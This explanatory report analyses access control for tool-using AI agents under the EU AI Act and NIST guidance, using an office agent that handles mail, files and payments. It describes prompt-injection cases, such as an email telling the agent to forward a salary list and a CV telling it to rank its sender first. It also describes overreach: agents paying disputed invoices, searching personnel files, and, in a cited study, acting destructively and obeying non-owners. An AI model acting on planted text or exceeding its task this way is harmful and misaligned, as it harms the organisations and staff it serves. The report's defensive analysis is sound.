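# Access control for AI agents under the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

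## AI agents, their permissions and the two sets of rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools are ordinary software, such as an email account, a database, a payment system or an environment that runs code. What an agent can do depends partly on its model and partly on its permissions, which are the actions its credentials allow in each system it reaches. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine whether a request is allowed.

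Two documents bear on how organisations should handle these permissions. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), published in July 2024, is binding law. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance. Both predate the present supply of agent tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world rather than only look things up.

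### How an agent acts

A company might give its administrative staff an AI agent that can read and send email, open personnel files and make payments. An employee might then type, "Pay the invoices that came in this week."

An AI agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the scaffolding or host, gives the model a goal and a list of tools with a description of each. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a search of the mail for the word "invoice" since Monday. The model cannot run the search itself, so the host executes the call with a credential that the mail system accepts, such as a password or digital token. The mail system returns the messages, which go back to the model as new input. The model then produces the next call, which might be to open an attachment, look up a supplier or pay 1,200 euros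 to an account. The loop ends when the model makes no further calls or when something stops it.

For Surapani and colleagues, a tool invocation is any request through which a model causes outside software to read, write, compute or transmit information. Reading data therefore counts, just as making a payment does. This broad definition is sensible because an agent can later send away what it has read.

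A conventional payroll program runs steps that its programmer fixed, so an administrator can work out beforehand what access it needs. An AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, partly based on material it has just read. The work also involves several parties and systems. One party requests the task, the model chooses the action, the host holds the credential, and the bank that receives the request may see only a valid credential.

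### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Access control sets out these permissions as rules and enforces them. People often confuse the three terms, but Surapani and colleagues distinguish them because each can fail on its own. For example, the company's payment system may correctly authenticate the office agent, from a token that only the agent holds, without establishing whether anyone wanted this supplier paid.

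Organisations write access rules in several styles. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job, so anyone acting as payroll clerk may open the payroll. Attribute-based rules depend on properties of the requester, the object and the circumstances, and might allow payments below 500 euros to suppliers already on file. Relationship-based rules depend on ties such as ownership or membership, so a manager may open her own team's files.

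Whatever the style of access control, the check has to sit outside the model. An instruction telling the agent to leave the personnel files alone is useful, but nothing enforces it. If the agent tries to open the files anyway and its credential allows it, it will succeed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, lists limits on access and instructions about the scope of the task as separate measures ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that the model's output should be an input to the authorisation decision, never the decision itself. They want a check at every tool call, whereas many deployments grant broad access once at the start.

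Least privilege is the principle that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. This is easy to apply to the payroll program but harder to apply to the office agent, which might handle an invoice on Monday and a sick-leave form on Tuesday, because nobody knows in advance which files it will have to open. An administrator who wants no interruptions will grant it access to everything. The alternative is to grant a permission when an action requires it and let it expire afterwards, but this requires a way to tell proper requests from improper ones. Permissions also tend to grow. Someone approves an agent to read a calendar, and later it gains access to mail, files or payments. Surapani and colleagues note that this expands the agent's reach without any new code, and they recommend fresh approval whenever its set of tools changes.

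Delegation means passing authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. Authority passes from a person through the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents to a tool, and it should narrow along the way. For example, a sub-agent that summarises a document does not need its parent's right to edit it. In practice, the narrowing often fails at the first step because people delegate in ordinary language. "Summarise this and send the report" expresses a goal but does not specify the recipients, the permitted files or when the permission ends. The technical permission behind it is even less specific. OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, can carry a permission such as "send email", but this does not specify the message's purpose or who may receive it. Newer extensions to the standard can record details of a single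 transaction, but they do not solve the harder problem of turning a sentence into limits that a machine can check.

Loose delegation allows the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program with wide authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. Suppose an employee who is not allowed to see the personnel files asks the office agent what a colleague earns. The file server accepts the agent's valid token, and the agent reads the files and answers the employee. This involves no theft or break-in. The server checked only that the agent had access to the files, and should have checked whether that access covered this person and this purpose.

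### Three ways the office agent's access can go wrong

An outsider may steal the agent's credentials. Many agents hold a static key, a fixed string of characters that works for anyone who has it, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from a thief with a copy. The attacker sends requests directly to the payment system under the agent's name, without involving the model. Tokens that expire quickly help, as do tokens that work only with a second secret that never leaves the agent's machine.

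An outsider may instead steer the agent without touching its credentials. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. For example, an email that looks like a supplier's query may contain a sentence telling the reader to forward the salary list to a certain address. The agent opens the email as part of its job, and the host executes the resulting calls with the agent's own valid credentials. An inbox is thus both a resource that access rules protect and a channel through which strangers can reach the model. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. Permission to read the personnel files and permission to send mail may each look reasonable to the administrator who grants them, but together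 they allow the agent to send the salary list outside the organisation.

An agent can also exceed its task without any outsider being involved, even when every permission it uses is valid. Asked to clear the overdue invoices, it might pay one that the company disputes, or search the personnel files for a manager's private number to hurry an approval along. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance uses the term "SI control incident" for serious cases, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. Unauthorised financial transactions are among its examples. A footnote excludes prompt injection because an agent that obeys a planted text has received an instruction, though from an adversary. The distinction is a little artificial for a company that has lost money, but it is useful for finding the cause.

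Stolen credentials, prompt injection and overreach call for different defences. Better authentication works against stolen credentials but does almost nothing about prompt injection or overreach, because in both the request really does come from the agent. Filters that look for planted instructions help only against prompt injection. Least privilege is the one measure that limits the damage in all three cases. If an agent can pay at most 500 euros at a time, no single payment can lose more than that, whoever or whatever prompted it. But the agent can still make many small payments, so the total needs a limit too, and Surapani and colleagues identify bounds on such accumulated effects as a main unsolved gap.

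### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, and carries the detailed requirements. Some other systems have only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot has to disclose that it is one. The rest face few or no obligations under the Act. A system's level depends mainly on its purpose, and broad permissions alone do not raise it.

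Duties also differ by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act has a separate chapter for providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many distinct tasks. In the office example, these roles could belong to three firms: a laboratory that trains the language model, a software company that builds and sells an agent based on it, and the company whose staff use the agent.

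In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did so because, according to the preamble, the technical standards that should show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (last updated 21 October 2026).

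The dates now run as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including staff AI literacy; the first eight prohibitions | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalties | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; start of enforcement | In force |
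| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems | In force |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state | Ahead |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | Ahead |
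| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I | Ahead |

The Parliament's timeline agrees with the text of the regulation on the new prohibitions and both high-risk dates, but not on when the Omnibus was adopted. The timeline, from European Parliament Research, gives 29 May 2026, whereas the regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The adopted text of Parliament's position (European Parliament, 2026) confirms the June date, so the timeline is probably wrong on this point. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported publication on 24 July. The law firm Cobalt gives 27 July for entry into force, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III uses would otherwise have begun.

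The postponement matters for permissions because most of the Act's requirements on human oversight, logging and cybersecurity are in the high-risk chapter. A company that runs an office agent in December 2026 must already comply with the prohibitions and any transparency duty that applies to it. It must also take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty the Omnibus softened from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy. Enforcement of the rules in force is under way. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, as well as AI systems that come from the same provider as the model inside them. National authorities deal with most other systems.

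Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A deployer can change what an agent does by connecting it to one more tool, but the article's wording does not settle whether adding a payment system to an existing agent is a significant change in its design.

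The Omnibus mentions agents by name in a new Annex XIV, which contains codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies", with "Agentic AI" as the example. The entry helps define which bodies may assess which systems, but it gives deployers no duties.

### The AI RMF and the change from AI to SI

The AI RMF, by contrast, is voluntary. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce it, but no organisation has to use it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. It contains no list of high-risk uses, so it covers the office agent whether the agent sorts job applications or orders paper.

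The framework's core has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Map establishes the context of a particular system and identifies its risks, Measure assesses and tracks those risks, and Manage prioritises and responds to them. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and has added companion documents, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

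NIST's recent work uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with this term in the language of the federal executive (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order does not use it in the ordinary technical sense of an intellect beyond the best human minds. It defines SI by reference to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. US federal documents therefore use "SI system" for an office agent that pays invoices, which EU law calls an AI system.

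In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert of 2 October 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein stresses that the order changes terminology but not the scope of federal law. Existing statutes, regulations and agency documents keep their wording unless they are amended. This could change, because the order also calls for the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition.

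NIST has adopted the term in new publications. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting about "SI incidents", and on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", open for comment until 18 December. The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, uses the term "agentic SI" in a framework for its examiners. Usage is not yet uniform. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms appear side by side on the web pages of several departments.

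The AI RMF appears to have kept its text and its name. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page has a notice that version 1.0 is under revision, and NIST's resource centre still listed the revised version as in progress in August 2026. In July 2025 the White House had asked for the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns an agent's permissions. NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page has the new term as its title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" below it.

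## When EU law treats an agent as high-risk, and who is responsible

The AI Act does not define agents, so its rules on AI systems apply to an agent only if it counts as an AI system. How strict those rules are depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider supplies the agent. A company that uses the agent for a different purpose can take on the provider's duties.

### Why an agent is an AI system

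The office agent meets every required element of the definition in Article 3(1). It is machine-based, since it consists of a model and other software. It operates with some autonomy, because the employee asks for the invoices to be paid and the model chooses the steps. It has an objective, and it infers what to output next from its input, such as the messages that the mail system returns. Those outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", as when a tool call moves 1,200 euros. Under the definition, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment but does not have to, so an agent that never learns from its work still qualifies.

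Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They point out that "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that ask before every action and agents that never ask, so an approval step does not take an agent outside the Act. The payroll program that runs fixed steps may well be outside the Act, since not all automation meets the definition.

The European Commission's help desk for the Act takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* It says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system. Agents therefore need no category of their own, and the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission picks out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents. But it calls its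 regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage", because the technology is recent and changing fast. The definition almost certainly covers agents, but it is much less clear how each duty applies to software that picks its own steps. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues could find no guidance from the AI Office specifically on agents.

In the office example, the laboratory is responsible for the model, and the software company is responsible for the agent built on it. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established.

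### Two routes into the high-risk category

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. An agent that suggests diagnoses can be high-risk under this rule, as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the rule. A system used only for convenience, user assistance or automation unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. An agent that handles mail and invoices is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

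Article 6(2) concerns uses, and matters far more for office software. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex covers only particular uses within each of these areas, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it. For employment, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection. Point 4(b) covers decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal, task allocation based on personal traits, and performance monitoring.

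The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the most detailed interpretation of these rules. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the final text is scheduled to be adopted at the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

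Under the draft, whether a use falls under Annex III depends only on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement "has no effect", the European Commission writes, because it does not change what the system is for. A tool that ranks candidates still falls under the annex if a recruiter reviews every ranking. The same reasoning applies to permissions, since taking away an agent's right to send mail does not change its purpose.

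Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. The evidence includes instructions for use, technical documentation, sales material and other statements, so a provider cannot describe a narrow use in the manual and advertise a broader one. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse. Misuse does not normally determine whether a system is high-risk, because it falls outside the intended purpose.

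The draft weakens this separation for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including them. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. At least on this reading, a vendor that advertises an agent for "all your office work" would therefore find it hard to argue later that it never intended the agent to be used for recruitment.

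The European Commission's draft would also treat several AI systems as one system when they jointly influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Without this rule, a vendor could have one sub-agent extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description and a third draft the shortlist, and present each as harmless.

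### The exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under Annex III if at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by polishing a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
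- It performs a task preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database, where a prospective customer can look it up. National authorities can check the result and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks self-assessment "significantly raises the stakes for providers", because a classification can affect other firms in the supply chain.

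In the draft's recruitment examples, the European Commission would exempt a system that books interviews by comparing calendars, one that acknowledges applications, and one that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. It would not exempt a system that scores applicants' answers or sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit". A general input to a decision, such as a reference to the relevant legal provisions, can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation about the case cannot.

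An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions, so it is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision. The Act takes the term from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Profiling does not make an agent high-risk if its use falls outside Annex III, as with a sales agent that estimates which customers are likely to buy. Such an agent may well be profiling customers, and data protection law will apply.

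### One design, different tiers

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories and match each category with the laws that its agents' actions trigger. Most of these agents share a basic design, a language model that makes tool calls, but the AI Act treats them very differently.

| Agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, changes orders, pays refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if part of certain credit or insurance decisions |
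| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews | High-risk under Annex III, point 4(a) |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts outreach, runs campaigns | Transparency duties |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency duties, unless it feeds a high-risk decision |
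| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | High-risk if it serves critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk under Annex I as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Drafts mail, books meetings and travel | Transparency duties |

Some of these entries are too broad to settle a particular case. Nannini and colleagues mark healthcare agents as high-risk by definition, but add that the agent's purpose has to meet the definition of a medical device, which an agent that only books appointments may not do. A recruitment agent could use an exemption if it schedules interviews from calendars alone, but not if it picks the slots according to applicants' attributes. Credit checks count as high-risk only when they concern natural persons, so on the Commission's reading, a finance agent that studies corporate customers' balance sheets is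 not high-risk.

The Act classifies agents by whose safety or rights their use may affect. This is a reasonable basis for protecting job applicants, but a poor measure of how much damage an agent's permissions allow. Under the categories in the table, a recruitment agent that can only read CVs is high-risk, while a finance agent that can empty a company's bank account usually is not.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

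The software company is initially the office agent's provider, and the employer is its deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations in three situations. The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

The first is rebranding, where a company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract may allocate the obligations differently. The second is a substantial modification of a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. Connecting new tools to an agent or gradual changes in its behaviour might count as substantial modifications, but neither point is settled. The third is repurposing, where a company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

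In each of these cases, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it still has duties to the new provider. The Omnibus spelled out that it must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

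The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists these and guidance on substantial modification among the documents the AI Office was still developing in June.

### From summarising mail to ranking applicants

Suppose the employer bought the office agent to summarise mail and draft replies. The taxonomy classifies it as a personal assistant, which carries transparency duties but is not high-risk. The employer then advertises a sales job, and forty applications arrive in the inbox that the agent already reads. A manager asks the agent to go through them and list the ten best in order.

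The agent still has the same model, tools and credentials, and it can read the applications with the permissions it used for the summaries. An access rule that checks only whether the agent may open this inbox will allow the request.

Ranking applicants makes the agent high-risk, because Annex III, point 4(a) names both analysing applications and evaluating candidates. This holds even though the manager will choose whom to invite, since the European Commission gives ranking tools as an example of high-risk systems even where recruiters can override the result. The exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't apply because the ranking evaluates individual cases. The agent also uses personal data to assess each applicant's suitability, which is profiling and therefore rules out every exemption.

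The obligations of the software company and the employer then depend on how the company described its product. If it sold the agent for tasks that included screening applicants, the agent was high-risk from the start. The software company has a provider's obligations, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The employer has a deployer's obligations, including human oversight and keeping logs. The draft guidelines lead to the same division if the company marketed the agent for general office work and did not consistently exclude recruitment.

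If the software company's terms, manual and advertising all ruled out recruitment, the employer has changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider, and it remains the deployer because it also uses the system. The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, but the employer would have to document and assess an agent that another firm built on a third firm's model. A clear prohibition also releases the software company from its duty to help the employer. A clause that forbids only recruitment is probably enough, though a statement against all high-risk uses would fit the wording of Article 25(2) better.

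The employer may have one remaining argument under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provision exempts certain free and open-source components but has no exception for a supplier that forbade the use. It is unclear whether the employer could invoke it against a software company released under Article 25(2). In practice, an employer in this position has little choice but to stop the ranking or buy a product meant for that purpose.

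A software company may remain the provider if it bans CV sorting only in the small print. Under the Commission's draft, the ban would not count if the company's website shows the agent sorting CVs.

It is also unclear how much use modifies a system's purpose. Article 25 sets no minimum and does not distinguish between a company that adopts the agent for all its hiring and one manager who tries it once against company policy. The second case looks more like employee misuse than a new purpose, but an employer would be unwise to rely on that reading. These duties start in December 2027, so the manager's request in December 2026 does not trigger them.

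The same risk arises if a manager asks which team members take longest to answer customers, because that comes close to monitoring performance under point 4(b). Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, allocating desks or lunch breaks within a shift is ordinary management and does not affect the terms of employment.

Nannini and colleagues advise operators of general-purpose agent platforms either to exclude sensitive uses through contracts and technical controls, or to design for the strictest tier they can foresee. A deployer can similarly route applications to a mailbox that the agent cannot open. This is crude because it also stops the agent from acknowledging applications, but it does not depend on every manager knowing Annex III.

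### What binds a deployer when the agent is not high-risk

While the office agent only summarises mail, three articles of the Act still matter to the employer, and all three are in force.

The amended AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers the employer's staff and anyone else who operates the agent on the employer's behalf. The employer has to take account of their knowledge and the context of use. Sensible training would cover the requests that could make the agent high-risk and instructions planted in incoming mail.

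The prohibitions in Article 5 apply however an agent is classified. Besides the bans on manipulation and exploitation, an employer has to consider the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. In its discussion of such data, the European Commission includes how a person types but not the content of the text. An agent that judges an employee's mood from the wording of an email therefore probably falls outside the ban, but one that judges it from the voice in a recorded call falls under it. The new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material cover a deployer only if it uses a system for that purpose.

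Article 50 sets two transparency duties for providers and two for deployers, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* includes agents among these systems. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

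Article 50(1) requires the software company, not the employer, to design the office agent so that it makes clear to suppliers that an AI system is writing to them. Articles 4, 5 and 50 set no general limit on which files the agent may open or how much it may pay.

### Fines

The maximum fines under Article 99 depend on the type of breach. EU AI Act Risk Classifier's *Methodology* gives the maximums for prohibited practices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives those for breaches of Article 50, and the same maximums apply to breaches of the main high-risk duties.

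| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems; duties to assist other providers (Article 25(2) and (4)); transparency (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | No general EU figure; national law sets the penalty |

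The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. A large company with a turnover of €400 million that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of at most €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €12 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is €600,000. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

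The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises. Under the EU's amended rules, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% for breaches that Article 99 does not list, which would include a failure to support AI literacy. It supervises a deployer only if that deployer is the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An employer that buys its office agent from an unrelated software company answers to a national authority instead.

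## What the AI Act requires on access control

No article of the AI Act limits which files an agent may open, which tools it may call or how much money it may move, even if the agent is high-risk. Any such limit has to follow from more general duties. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks (Article 9), supply instructions for use (Article 13) and make the system accurate, robust and secure (Article 15). The deployer must follow the instructions (Article 26). For the uses listed in Annex III, these duties start in December 2027.

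Suppose the software company also sells a version of its office agent for recruitment. This version reads the applications in a mailbox and ranks the candidates, so it is high-risk. The employer's mail system could also let it send and delete messages, and an administrator could connect it to the personnel files.

### Access to data used to correct bias

The Act's most detailed access rules protect sensitive personal data used to check for bias. To find out whether the recruitment agent ranks disabled applicants lower, somebody has to know which applicants are disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits its use where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, include "strict controls and documentation of the access". Only authorised persons with a duty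 of confidentiality may see the data, and nobody may pass it to other parties. Whoever holds it must delete it once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They may not use it if synthetic or anonymised data would do.

These safeguards used to be in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended the permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to other AI systems. According to its preamble, bias can also result from what deployers do. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can test for bias before the high-risk rules start.

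Article 4a regulates which people may see the data, but it can also restrict an agent. If the employer keeps its test data in a folder that the office agent can search, any employee can obtain the data by asking the agent, so the employer no longer meets the condition on authorised persons. The article does not affect an agent's access to ordinary mail, invoices or payments.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

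Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. In the adopted text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, though commentators differ in how they number them.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans can help achieve this.

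Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not mention credentials, permissions or tools. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves the provider considerable discretion.

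### The argument for least privilege outside the model

Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 nevertheless requires least privilege for agents, enforced outside the model. They cite paragraph 4, but the rule they describe is the one in paragraph 5. They also paraphrase it as covering "unauthorised use", which is broader than the adopted wording. Their argument has five steps:

1. A high-risk system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance.
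2. Tools give outsiders a way to do this. Through prompt injection, they can turn permissions that the agent properly holds to harmful ends.
3. An instruction to the model does not reliably prevent this, since a prompt injection, a user's trick for getting round its training or unforeseen behaviour can defeat it.
4. A limit in the tool interface does prevent the forbidden action, because the model cannot use a function that the interface does not offer.
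5. A high-risk agent therefore complies only if its interface makes restricted actions impossible and grants no more than the task needs.

In their example, an agent that summarises a user's email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. The connection to the mail system should therefore offer only the read function, whatever the prompt contains. If an attacker plants a message telling the agent to forward the salary list, the agent has no function for sending it.

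Nannini and colleagues draw further requirements from the same reasoning. An agent should not be able to do more for a user than the user may do alone, and it should lose privileges when it handles less trusted input. They would also restrict open-ended abilities such as running arbitrary code. If the mail agent could write and run its own program, it might reach the mail server without going through the restricted interface.

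The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is good. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked deployed agents that had email, persistent memory and command-line access. The agents carried out destructive actions on their systems and complied with requests from people who were not their owners. Nannini and colleagues also cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that existing defences reduce individual failures but do not stop an agent from doing harm within its permitted scope.

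Step 5 is the weak point. The earlier steps show that a limit in the interface works, but paragraph 5 requires appropriate measures without prescribing this one. A provider could argue that having a person approve every outgoing message is enough. The argument for a limit is strongest for permissions that the task never uses. Removing the mail agent's right to delete messages has almost no downside, and a provider would find it hard to explain why leaving it in place was appropriate. The argument is weaker when the task needs the permission. If the recruitment agent also invites candidates to interviews, it has to send mail, and the provider can only narrow the list of recipients or fix the wording in advance.

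Article 15 does not apply to the mail agent, because an agent that only summarises mail is not high-risk. The same reasoning about access does apply to the recruitment agent, which needs to read applications but not the rest of the company's mail. Read-only access would still not fully satisfy paragraph 5, because an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to rank that applicant first. This would alter the system's outputs without any forbidden tool call, so the provider would need other defences.

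### How far the duties cover the three failures

An agent's access can fail through stolen credentials, prompt injection or overreach, and paragraph 5 fits prompt injection best. In a prompt injection, a third party alters the agent's use by sending it text designed to make the model err. The sender may be entitled to send an email, so "unauthorised" has to mean that nobody authorised them to direct the agent.

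A thief with the agent's key is also an unauthorised third party, but the rest of the wording is harder to apply. If the thief sends requests directly to the payment system, the agent's outputs and performance do not change, so a provider might argue that only the payment system was attacked. The better reading is probably that the key is part of the agent and the thief has altered the agent's use, particularly if the provider designed the agent to rely on a static key.

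Employees are a harder case because someone who gets the agent to reveal a colleague's salary is an authorised user of the agent, and it is doubtful whether a deployer's own staff count as third parties. Nannini and colleagues' rule that an agent should never exceed the user's rights would prevent such a disclosure, but it is uncertain whether paragraph 5 supports that rule.

Paragraph 5 does not cover overreach, because no third party is trying to alter anything. The robustness rule in paragraph 4 covers part of the gap. If an agent with payment rights misreads a note and pays a disputed invoice, that is an error within the system, and a cap on payments could count as a fail-safe. The Act does not define "error", and it is less clear that an agent commits one when it searches the personnel files for a manager's private number to speed up an approval. The model may have read everything correctly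 and picked an effective way to reach its goal. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to close gaps of this kind between the Act's legal terms and machine-learning research, partly to inform the standards and benchmarks for Article 15.

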